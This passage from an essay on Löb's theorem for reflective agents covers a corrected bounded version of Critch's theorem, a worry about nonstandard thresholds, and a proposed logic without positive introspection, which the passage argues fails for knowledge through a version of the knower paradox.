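The published proof had a gap. Levine reports that an AI model found it in 2026 while checking an open problem about the theorem, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version for a specific theory based on PA, and Lean has checked it. Critch had assumed that the length needed to verify a proof inside the system is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker, polynomial bound for their system, which is enough.

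In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) raised a different worry about an early draft of Critch's paper. T has nonstandard models, so the threshold K might be an infinite number in one of them, and no real program could then search far enough. In the version by Duclaux and colleagues, the threshold is an ordinary number. But they don't calculate it, so we can't tell from the theorem whether any particular agent's limit is high enough for the effect to appear.

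### Logics without Löb's theorem

Löb's proof needs a self-referential sentence and the facts P1 to P3, so we could avoid the theorem by giving up one of these. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* tries this for logics of knowledge and belief. It keeps self-reference, because people can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, and drops the counterpart of P3. This is "positive introspection", the assumption that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ. It drops the same assumption about belief.

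The paper also has to drop "negative introspection", the principle that an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't. For knowledge, negative introspection implies positive introspection when combined with the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, which the paper keeps. The paper also assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent, that it knows every theorem of the logic, and that it draws the logical consequences of what it knows.

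The paper replaces introspection with a weaker condition on belief. In the stronger of its two logics, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing φ. In the weaker logic, only its knowledge has to be consistent with this.

An agent without positive introspection can have trouble predicting its own actions. Suppose such an agent always takes an umbrella when it knows that it is raining. It knows this rule and knows that it is raining, but it can't infer that it will take an umbrella, because it would also have to know that it knows that it is raining. The agent could still use a notebook. If it reads that it once knew φ, it can conclude φ, because whatever it knew was true.

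For knowledge, however, this repair doesn't work if the language contains self-referential sentences. Let D be the sentence "the agent doesn't know D".

1. Suppose the agent knows D. Then D is true, so the agent doesn't know D, which is a contradiction. So the agent doesn't know D.
2. This is what D says, so D is true.
3. We have now proved D in the logic. The agent knows every theorem of the logic, so it knows D, which contradicts line 1.

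This is a version of the knower paradox. It doesn't use positive introspection, so dropping that assumption can't prevent it. The paper shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from its axioms, but the models it uses for this contain no sentence like D. The argument doesn't apply to belief, because a belief can be false, so the belief half of the proposal may still work.

To keep both self-reference and knowledge, we would have to give up either the principle that whatever the agent knows is true or the rule that it knows every theorem of the logic. The paper discusses giving up the first but keeps it, because without it an agent could "know" something false.
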